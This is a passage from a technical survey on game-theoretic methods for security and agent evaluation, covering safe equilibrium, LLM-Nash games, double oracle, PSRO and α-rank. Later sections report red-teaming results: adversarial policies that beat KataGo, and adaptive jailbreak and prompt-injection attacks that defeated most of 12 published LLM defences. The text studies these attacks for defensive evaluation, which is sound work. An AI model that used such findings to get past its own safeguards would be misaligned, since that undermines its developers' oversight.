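Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate on the best-fitting candidates if the true conditions stop changing. If play also settles, it does so at a version of Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their performance guarantee requires the chosen model to predict the next $\ell$ steps correctly. The shortfall is then at most $2\gamma^{\ell}/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the simple strategy, where $\gamma$ is the value of a cost one step later relative to the same cost now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is below 1 only when $\ell$ is at least 29, and the computation grows exponentially with $\ell$.

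Hammar and colleagues built a digital twin with 64 virtual servers for their experiments. Four of the five tests were simulations based on alerts measured on the twin. In one, the defender had to infer whether the attacker was planning one step ahead or two, and its beliefs converged on the right answer after five steps. Learning took about 7 minutes with two candidates for the attacker's planning horizon and 137 minutes with eight. Fictitious play took roughly 4,800 minutes to come close to a Nash equilibrium, but the researchers warn against a direct comparison because the methods are designed to find different equilibria under different assumptions about information.

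The fifth test ran on the twin and compared the method with two settings of Snort, an intrusion-detection program. One setting blocked traffic that raised high-priority alerts, and the other blocked traffic that raised medium-priority alerts. The new method was among the two that blocked the least legitimate traffic, with the high-priority setting, and among the two that blocked the most attack traffic, with the medium-priority setting.

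The method's advantage came from adapting. At first, attack traffic was three times as likely as legitimate traffic to raise a medium-priority alert. After step 50 it was only a third as likely, so a fixed rule about such alerts would be wrong either before or after the change. But the defender's two candidate models matched the two true alert patterns, and the attacker followed a fixed strategy. The test therefore shows that the defender can recognise a change between patterns it already has models for, but not how well it copes when every candidate is wrong.

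One simulation did cover that case. Every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates of up to 80%. Its beliefs settled on the best-fitting candidates, as the theorem predicts. In other simulations, the defender's costs rose as its beliefs moved further from the truth.

### Opponents who may be out to do harm

A defender may also understand the game perfectly and still doubt that the attacker is rational. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, lets the defender state a probability $\varepsilon$ that the attacker behaves arbitrarily. In the formal definition, "arbitrarily" means in the worst possible way for the defender. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the attacker best-responds, and the defender best-responds to the combination. (Both players can have such doubts in the general version.)

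In Ganzfried's version of chicken, a crash costs each driver 10, and a driver who swerves alone loses 1 to the other. In the mixed equilibrium, both go straight 10% of the time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other driver is malicious and will certainly go straight. If the other driver is rational, he then goes straight less often, so the total chance that he goes straight stays at 10% and the advice to the first driver doesn't change. Once the chance of malice exceeds 10%, the first driver's only safe equilibrium strategy is to swerve every time. A rational opponent then always goes straight, and the first driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1. A small change in the chance of malice, which nobody can measure precisely, may therefore change the outcome a great deal.

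Ganzfried's security example has three targets. The worst-case payoffs below follow from the game's payoff table:

| Chance of a malicious attacker | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Defender's worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The last row is the maximin strategy. In this example it is the sensible choice at every level of doubt, because the defender's expected payoff is −0.96 in all three equilibria and only maximin guarantees it. Safe equilibrium is more useful in games like chicken, where a player who always plays safe gives up a meaningful amount of payoff.

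A safe equilibrium always exists. The proof splits each player into a rational part and a malicious part and applies Nash's theorem to the resulting four-player game. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, but Ganzfried's exact method took under a second on average for random two-player games with 20 actions each. With three players and only five actions each, it took almost eight minutes.

In a zero-sum game, a rational attacker already does the defender as much harm as possible, so the concept changes nothing. In the two-target game, the defender covers A two-thirds of the time for any $\varepsilon$.

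### Exploiting a prediction safely

To do better than the value of a zero-sum game, the defender needs a prediction of the attacker's behaviour. Suppose a model predicts that the attacker in the two-target game will strike A 90% of the time. With coverage $p$, the predicted loss is $6(1-p)\times 0.9 + 3p \times 0.1 = 5.4 - 5.1p$. The worst-case loss is the larger of $6(1-p)$ and $3p$.

| Coverage of A | Predicted loss | Worst-case loss |
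|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 |

Above 2/3, each extra point of worst-case loss brings 1.7 points of predicted improvement. A defender that can tolerate a worst case of 2.4 should therefore choose 0.8.

*Restricted Nash response*, which Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed in 2007, treats the choice as a question of how much to trust the prediction. It assumes that the attacker follows the prediction with probability $w$ and otherwise best-responds to the defender. In the two-target game, the defender should keep coverage at 2/3 if $w$ is below about 0.37 and always guard A if it is higher. According to Ganzfried, earlier work found that some values of $w$ greatly reduce a player's exploitability while giving up little of the gain from exploiting the opponent. The two-target game is too simple to have such values, because the trade-off between the two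 losses is linear.

Even if the prediction is quite inaccurate, a defender who always guards A loses less than 2 a day as long as the attacker strikes A on more than a third of days. The greater danger is that the attacker notices the new coverage and moves to B.

Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2015 that a defender in a repeated zero-sum game can sometimes exploit mistakes without giving up its long-run guarantee. The defender adjusts its risk as play continues, never risking more than the opponent has already given away. Suppose there is a third, unguarded target worth 1. An attacker who strikes it gains 1 less than the game's value of 2. The defender can then spend one day at A, where its worst-case loss is 3, because its total loss over the two days is at most 4, the same as in two days of equilibrium play.

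Without the third target, the defender can never gain this margin, because equilibrium coverage leaves them with an average loss of 2 wherever the attacker strikes. Any attempt to exploit an attacker's habit of striking A therefore puts the guarantee at risk.

### Choosing prompts instead of actions

The operator of a language model usually chooses its instructions and leaves the actions to the model. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, Zhu (2025) treats the prompt as the player's choice. A fixed model turns each prompt and the player's information into probabilities over actions. In an *LLM-Nash equilibrium*, neither player can raise its expected payoff by changing its prompt.

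Suppose the defender in the two-target game has two prompts, which make its model guard A 90% or 75% of the time, and the attacker has two, which make its model strike A 80% or 20% of the time. In equilibrium, the defender uses the 75% prompt, the attacker uses the 20% prompt, and the defender loses 2.1 a day. Neither side plays its Nash odds, because no available prompt produces them. If the defender's second prompt gave 50% instead of 75%, no fixed pair of prompts would be stable, so the players would have to choose between their prompts at random, and average coverage of A would return to 2/3.

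Zhu proves that an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many prompts and can randomise among them. This follows from Nash's theorem, with prompts in place of actions. Zhu also proves that, against a fixed opponent, the best prompt never gives a higher payoff than the best mixed strategy. This follows directly because every prompt produces a mixed strategy.

In the paper's example, rock-paper-scissors with two prompts per player, Zhu assumes that neither player can gain by switching prompts, but with the stated payoffs one of them could. Recalculating the payoffs from the stated odds gives zero for every pair of prompts, so every pair is an equilibrium.

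The paper with the deceptive email defines the leader-follower version but gives no existence theorem. Zhu states that all of the follower's optimal prompts lead to the same behaviour, but this can fail when two prompts are equally good for the follower and produce different actions. The leader may care a great deal about which prompt the follower uses, as in the tie-breaking problems of security games.

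In another variant, the leader doesn't know how the follower responds and uses whichever of several conjectures fits best. This resembles Berk-Nash equilibrium, but Zhu measures the misfit in the opposite direction, averaging over the conjecture's predictions instead of the follower's actual behaviour. Bayesian learning minimises the Berk-Nash measure, so Esponda and Pouzo's convergence result doesn't carry over directly.

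To use either version, an analyst would have to measure the actions each prompt produces, and measure them again whenever the operator changes the prompts or the model.

### Could any of these concepts turn out to be wrong?

The analyst has to supply part of each concept, such as a penalty for computation or a list of models, and critics can object that the right choice would fit any behaviour. Halpern and Pass concede that in computational equilibrium, any strategy a computer can carry out becomes optimal if every alternative is penalised heavily enough. They reply that people do stick with inferior strategies because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but an analyst could still invent a penalty after seeing the behaviour.

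They also propose a test, which is a better answer. If people cooperate because counting rounds is a burden, showing them how many rounds remain should make them defect more near the end. If it makes no difference, the explanation is probably wrong. The test would be easy to run on language models, since the researcher only has to add the number of remaining rounds to the prompt.

Berk-Nash equilibrium is just as flexible if the analyst picks the candidate models after seeing how the players behave. A player who considers only one model, in which guarding B is always best, will guard B forever. Naming the candidate models in advance makes the predictions strict. In the weekly coverage example, the prediction is that a defender whose records show strikes on A on 40% of days will guard A full-time. If the defender kept coverage at 0.8, the analyst would have been wrong about the defender's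 model or reasoning. Hammar and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments, because they programmed the defender to reason as the theory assumes.

LLM-Nash equilibrium can also fit any observed behavior if the analyst chooses the list of prompts, since a player with only one prompt has nothing to switch to. With a fixed list and measured action probabilities, it predicts which prompts competing operators will end up using. None of these papers tests that prediction.

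The objection is weaker against safe equilibrium. Changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't change the predicted coverage in the two-target game, and it gives only three coverages in Ganzfried's security example, apart from the boundary values. Most possible behaviour would therefore contradict the concept's predictions. But Ganzfried offers it mainly as advice, and if malicious attackers are rare, it is hard to detect that the advice is bad.

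Safe exploitation is the easiest to check because it relies on an explicit forecast. If the attacker strikes A 90% of the time, independently each day, there is about a 1% chance of seeing 14 or fewer strikes on A in 20 days. A defender who sees that few should go back to a coverage of 2/3. Until then, a defender who covers A with probability 0.8 loses at most 2.4 a day on average, provided it has the targets and their values right.

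## Measuring agents by running them against each other

When nobody can predict from theory how an agent will play, researchers can run it against other agents and record what happens. An *empirical game* is a payoff table that they estimate from such runs. Each row or column stands for a whole agent, such as a language model with a particular prompt, and each entry is an average over many runs of one pairing. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the approach to studies of bidding and pricing programs around 2000, whose markets were too complicated to solve on paper. It works like this:

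1. Choose a set of agents for each side.
2. Run every pairing many times.
3. Average the results to fill in the payoff table, and work out how large the errors could be.
4. Solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium.
5. Search for an agent outside the table that would do better against this solution than the agents in it.
6. If the search finds one, add it, run it against the agents on the other side, and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

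Pre-trained agents suit this method well. Their weights stay the same, so researchers can run the same agent again next month, whereas a learning agent's results depend on how long it has been playing. Researchers also don't have to explain an agent's habits, because the measured payoffs already reflect them. But the runs have to resemble real use. If a model plays differently when the wording of the prompt changes, each wording needs its own row in the payoff matrix.

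### How far to trust the table

Wellman and colleagues give a standard bound on the number of runs needed. If payoffs span a range of $c$ and the table holds $k$ of them, then

$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2k/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

runs per pairing are enough for every average to be within $\epsilon$ of the truth, except with probability $\delta$. In the two-target game, the payoffs span 6 and the table has four entries. For 95% confidence that all four are within 0.1, the bound asks for about 9,100 runs per pairing, or 365 if errors of 0.5 are acceptable. With 50 agents on each side there are 2,500 pairings. An accuracy of 0.1 then takes about 20,700 runs of each, or 52 million in total.

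If every entry is within $\epsilon$ of the true payoff, a player at the table's equilibrium can gain at most $2\epsilon$ by switching to another agent in the table, because the estimated payoff from staying may be $\epsilon$ too high and the estimated payoff from switching $\epsilon$ too low.

Bounds of this kind are conservative. In a small auction game with 20 runs per pairing and payoffs spanning a range of 28, even a sharper bound that also uses their variance allowed for errors of about 5.6, which is too loose to be useful. Wellman and colleagues then tried *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded results and rebuilds the table from them to see how much the answer varies. The gain from switching averaged 0.24 over 50 redraws and stayed below 0.72 in about 95% of them. Because the game was small, they could also calculate the true gain, which was 0.01.

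Too few runs can also make a combination of strategies look like an equilibrium when it isn't. In a test on 100 random auction games, many of the equilibria found after 100 runs per combination were false, and these gradually disappeared as the number of runs rose to 1,000. More runs may take a lot of computation, though. In one supply-chain contest, each run took seven hours of processor time. Researchers cut the number of runs in that contest by up to half by correcting for luck, since an agent looks better than it is if customer demand happened to be high in its runs.

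### An equilibrium among the agents tried

If the set of agents is incomplete, an equilibrium of the table means only that nobody would gain by switching to another agent *in the table*. In one of the survey's examples, three bidders each bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next item is worth to them. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for all three to bid 0.3, which earns them 51.5 each. A bidder who switches to 0.5 gets 44.2. A bidder who switches to 0.4, which was not in the original table, gets about 50.5, so all three bidding 0.3 is still an equilibrium when 0.4 is added.

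However, the equilibrium is at 0.3, the lowest fraction in the table. A lower fraction might do better, which is a good reason to extend the range. The table also leaves out bidders who think ahead to later auctions, and they could beat all the fixed fractions.

Researchers can check whether a pairing of agents is an equilibrium without filling in the whole table. With 100 agents on each side, the table has 10,000 pairings, but the check requires only that pairing and the 198 others in which one side has switched agents.

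### Double oracle on the two-target game

The *double-oracle* method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, automates the search for better strategies. An *oracle* here is any procedure that finds a best response to a given opponent. The method solves a small table, asks the oracle for each side's best response to the solution, adds these responses to the table and solves it again. In the two-target game, starting from "guard A" against "attack A", this gives:

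| Guard's options | Attacker's options | Solution of the table | Defender's loss | To add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Guard A, attack A | 0 | Attack B |
| A | A, B | Guard A, attack B | 3 | Guard B |
| A, B | A, B | Guard A 2/3 of the time, attack A 1/3 of the time | 2 | Nothing |

The first table makes the defender look perfectly safe because the attacker has no way to strike the unguarded target, while the second makes the defender look worse off than it is because the guard can't move. So the value of an unfinished table can be too high or too low. It is correct once neither side has a better response anywhere in the full game.

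"The full game" means the game that the oracle searches. If that game leaves out a third target, C, worth 5, the method still stops at a loss of 2. Adding "attack C" then raises the defender's loss to 5, and letting the guard stand at C lowers it to about 2.86. The guard should then cover A 52% of the time, C 43% and B 5%.

Double oracle always finishes in a finite game, since each round adds at least one new strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even for games far too large to write down, but they also prove that the method can be extremely slow. In one of their examples, two players each pick a number, and the larger number wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number allowed. But if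 the highest number in the table is 7, the best response is 8, because it wins 2, so the method climbs one step per round. With a million numbers and a random start, it typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, and the best opponent can still win 2 until the end.

Stopping double oracle early can also leave a player with a worse strategy than the one they started with. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, in which strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2, and strategies 1 and 3 draw. A player who starts with strategy 1 can lose at most 1. Double oracle then adds strategy 2 and plays it all the time, because it is the better of the two strategies in the table. A player who stops there can lose 2.

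McAleer and colleagues instead choose the mix of available strategies with the best worst-case result against any opponent, including those not yet in the table. In the example, this mix plays strategy 1 two-thirds of the time and strategy 2 the rest, and loses at most 2/3. If the calculations are exact, a player's worst-case result never gets worse from one round to the next. The version for large games loses this guarantee because it relies on trained opponents, but it did better than the standard method in all of the paper's experiments.

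### Policy-space response oracles

In a game like StarCraft, nobody can calculate a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracle with *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network improves by trial and error on its own payoff. They called the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. In each round, it does the following:

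1. Solve the current table to get a mix of opponents for each side.
2. For each side, train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mix, whose own policies stay fixed.
3. Run the new policies against the existing ones, fill in the missing entries and start the next round.

The fixed opponents make training more stable because the problem doesn't change while the new policy is learning. They also make the policy less likely to work only against one particular training opponent, a fault that Lanctot and colleagues found in agents that learned together.

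Methods based on PSRO have done very well at StarCraft and at a version of the board game Stratego. In security, Schroeder de Witt mentions work that uses double oracle to decide which intrusion alerts to investigate first, pitting the defender's randomised rule against an attacker who best-responds to it.

This takes a lot of computation, however. With 50 policies per player, a full table has 2,500 combinations for two players and 6.25 million for four. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies running these games as the main use of computation. Each new policy must also be trained.

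A failed training run can be harder to notice than an expensive one. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data and may still not find a good response. If it misses a profitable one, PSRO may stop too early and return an unfinished table as the answer.

The new policies can also be too specialised. If the attacker in the current solution always strikes A, a guard trained against it never sees a strike on B and doesn't learn how to respond to one. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every policy in the table at least a small share of the training mix. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes many other ways to choose the mix, and Wellman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which is best for a given game.

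The theory also covers mainly two-player zero-sum games. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the usual guarantees don't hold outside them. Other games may have several equilibria, and PSRO may find one but miss those that matter more to the defender.

### What a trained attacker can prove

A single round of this process can also test a finished agent. The tester freezes the agent, trains an attacker against it and measures how much the attacker wins. Weis and colleagues similarly trained one agent to extort another whose weights they had frozen.

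The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible attacker does at least as well as the one that training found. Suppose the frozen agent guards A 90% of the time. An attacker who strikes B wins 2.7 on average, so the exploitability is 0.7. But if training gets stuck on striking A, the attacker wins only 0.6 on average, and the frozen agent seems to have no weakness.

Longer training and several different kinds of attacker can raise the lower bound, but they can't turn it into an upper bound. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term *resource-bounded* Nash equilibrium for the result when the search finds no improvement for any player. It means that the search, with the resources it had, did not refute that the result is a Nash equilibrium. An upper bound requires checking every response or proving that the unchecked ones can't do better. That is easy in the two-target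 game, which has two possible attacks, but infeasible for most language-model agents.

Even the lower bound can be wrong. For example, if a tester trains 20 attackers and reports the highest score, luck has probably inflated that score. The tester should pick the best attacker and then measure it again on new runs.

Outside zero-sum games, the attacker's training objective also matters. Under the Stackelberg coverage of the four-target game, all targets are equally good for the attacker, so an attacker trained to maximise its own payoff might settle on target 1, where the defender gets −0.5. An attacker trained to hurt the defender would choose target 4, where the defender gets −4.67. A tester who doesn't know what real attackers want should train both kinds.

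### Adversarial policies in Go

The best-known result of this kind comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against the program KataGo, at settings where it plays far better than any human. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players swap colours, equilibrium play gives each side 0.5. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

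The attackers won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. It had probably seen few of the positions the attackers steered it into, because it would rarely play that way itself. Its very high rating against ordinary opponents was therefore no evidence of low exploitability.

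Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three further defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. In double-oracle terms, each defence added a row to the table and each new attacker added a column, and the process had not yet converged.

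These results show that training against known attacks may not remove the weakness those attacks exploit. They are several years old and concern particular programs, so they don't measure how exploitable today's Go programs are.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often test the defences of language models against a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, compares such tests with ones in which the attacker adapts to the defence. It covers *jailbreaks*, which get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and *prompt injections*, which hide instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user.

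The researchers examined 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A fixed list has the same flaw as the first table in the double-oracle example. A guard who never leaves A has a perfect record against an attacker who always strikes A, but only until the attacker tries B. Fixed lists are still useful because they take little compute and test every defence in the same way. A developer can use one to check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. But a good score on a fixed list is weak evidence that a defence will hold against an attacker who has studied it.

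The 90% figure depends on how much effort the attackers put in, so it is not a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed. A real attacker may have fewer attempts or lose access after the first few failures. The result shows that the original tests greatly overstated how well most of these defences worked, but not that every possible defence would fail. If a future defence does well against adaptive attackers, their success rate will still be only a lower bound on how vulnerable it is.

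### Ranking agents that never settle

Exploitability measures how an agent performs against the opponent that does best against it. An organisation may instead want to know which of several agents people will end up using. Ranking the agents by win rate can be misleading if they beat one another in a cycle.

Suppose X beats Y in 90% of games, Y beats Z in 60%, and Z beats X in 60%. X has the highest average win rate, at 65%. But the best reply to X is Z, the best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X. If people keep switching to the best reply, the population never settles.

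A *sink equilibrium* is a set of outcomes where such a process ends up. Players may keep moving within the set, but no switch that benefits them leads out of it. Here the set contains all three agents. A fourth agent that loses to all the others would not be in it, because people would abandon that agent and never go back.

Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed a ranking based on this idea in *α-Rank* (2019). The method models a large population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally one member tries another agent, which then either takes over the population or dies out. The better the new agent does against the current one, the more likely it is to take over, and the parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly this depends on performance. When $\alpha$ is very large, the better of the two agents always prevails. The method ranks agents by the share of time that the population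 spends using each one in the long run, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains.

In the example, the population then spends a third of its time with each agent. The Nash equilibrium instead uses Z two-thirds of the time and X and Y one-sixth each. The equilibrium depends on how badly Y loses to X, while α-rank with a large $\alpha$ depends only on which agent beats which.

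Wellman and colleagues show α-rank results for 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. The four highest-ranked versions had all completed more than 93% of their training, and the top one had a share of 39%. But a version saved 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer, so more training had not steadily improved the program against every opponent.

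Unlike Nash equilibrium, α-rank always gives a single answer for a given $\alpha$, even when play would cycle forever. It is also usually easier to compute, although Bighashdel and colleagues note that the calculation becomes too large with very many players. However, small errors can completely change the ranking. If Y actually beats Z in 49% of games instead of 60%, Z beats both others, and its share jumps from one-third to 100%. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 games, so close contests need a lot of data. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) studies how to use the method when the payoffs are uncertain.

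α-rank is also a poor guide to how a defender should randomise. In the two-target game, profitable switches lead through all four combinations of guard and attack in a cycle. With a large $\alpha$, each combination gets a quarter of the time, so the guard would be at A only half the time and the defender would lose 2.25 on average instead of 2. Two no-regret learners would not behave like this, since their average play approaches the equilibrium odds. The ranking makes more sense where people replace whole agents, as companies do when they move from one language model to another.

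### Language models in an empirical game

Lee's 2026 pricing experiments come close to an empirical game for language models because they mixed models from different developers in the same market. Four shops and four models allow 35 different markets. With Lee's 20 runs per market and 200 rounds per run, a complete table would take 560,000 pricing decisions. That is feasible with cheap models but expensive with the strongest ones.

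Such a table could show whether one owner in an all-Claude market would gain by switching to DeepSeek, which single-model markets can't show. All-Claude markets were far more profitable than all-DeepSeek ones, but in mixed markets the DeepSeek shops earned more than their Claude rivals. If the owner would gain by switching, the all-Claude market is not an equilibrium of the table. If every owner then switched, they would all end up in the much less profitable all-DeepSeek market.

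Whether this would happen depends on whether a DeepSeek shop among three Claude shops earns more than a Claude shop among three other Claude shops. Even if DeepSeek earns more than its rivals in the mixed market, an owner could earn less by switching to it, because its arrival may lower every shop's profits, including its own.

Owners can also change the prompt, so each model would need several rows. The table would soon grow too large to fill, and researchers would have to search for profitable switches instead of running every combination.

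### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what they can establish:

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | A list of known attacks | How the agent does against those attacks |
| Empirical game | Many runs of each relevant pairing | That no agent in the table gains much by switching to another in it |
| Double oracle | Exact best responses | An equilibrium of the game as modelled |
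| PSRO | A simulator and a lot of training | A solution that training failed to improve on |
| Attacker trained against a frozen agent | Many practice games against the agent or a copy | That the agent can lose at least this much |
| α-rank | A payoff table | Which agents last if people keep switching to better ones |

When a new model appears, an empirical game needs new runs, but the old results remain valid. With 50 attackers and 50 defenders in the table, a new attacker adds 50 pairings. The solution and an α-rank ranking may both change a good deal. If a fourth agent that beats only Y joins the cycle of X, Y and Z, the long-run shares change from a third each to 30% for X, 20% for Y, 40% for Z and 10% for the new agent. Z takes the lead although none of its earlier results has changed.

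An exact solution of a zero-sum game holds up much better when new models appear. In the two-target game, the minimax guarantee already covers any new model that strikes A or B, so the defender doesn't need to test that model.

An unlisted action can undermine every method in the table. The exact solution fails if an attacker can strike target C. An empirical game includes an action only if one of its agents already uses it. A trained attacker may discover an action that nobody thought of, but only if the test environment allows it. In a simulated computer network, for example, an attacker can find an unusual route between two machines, but it can't phone an employee and ask for a password unless the simulation includes phones and employees.
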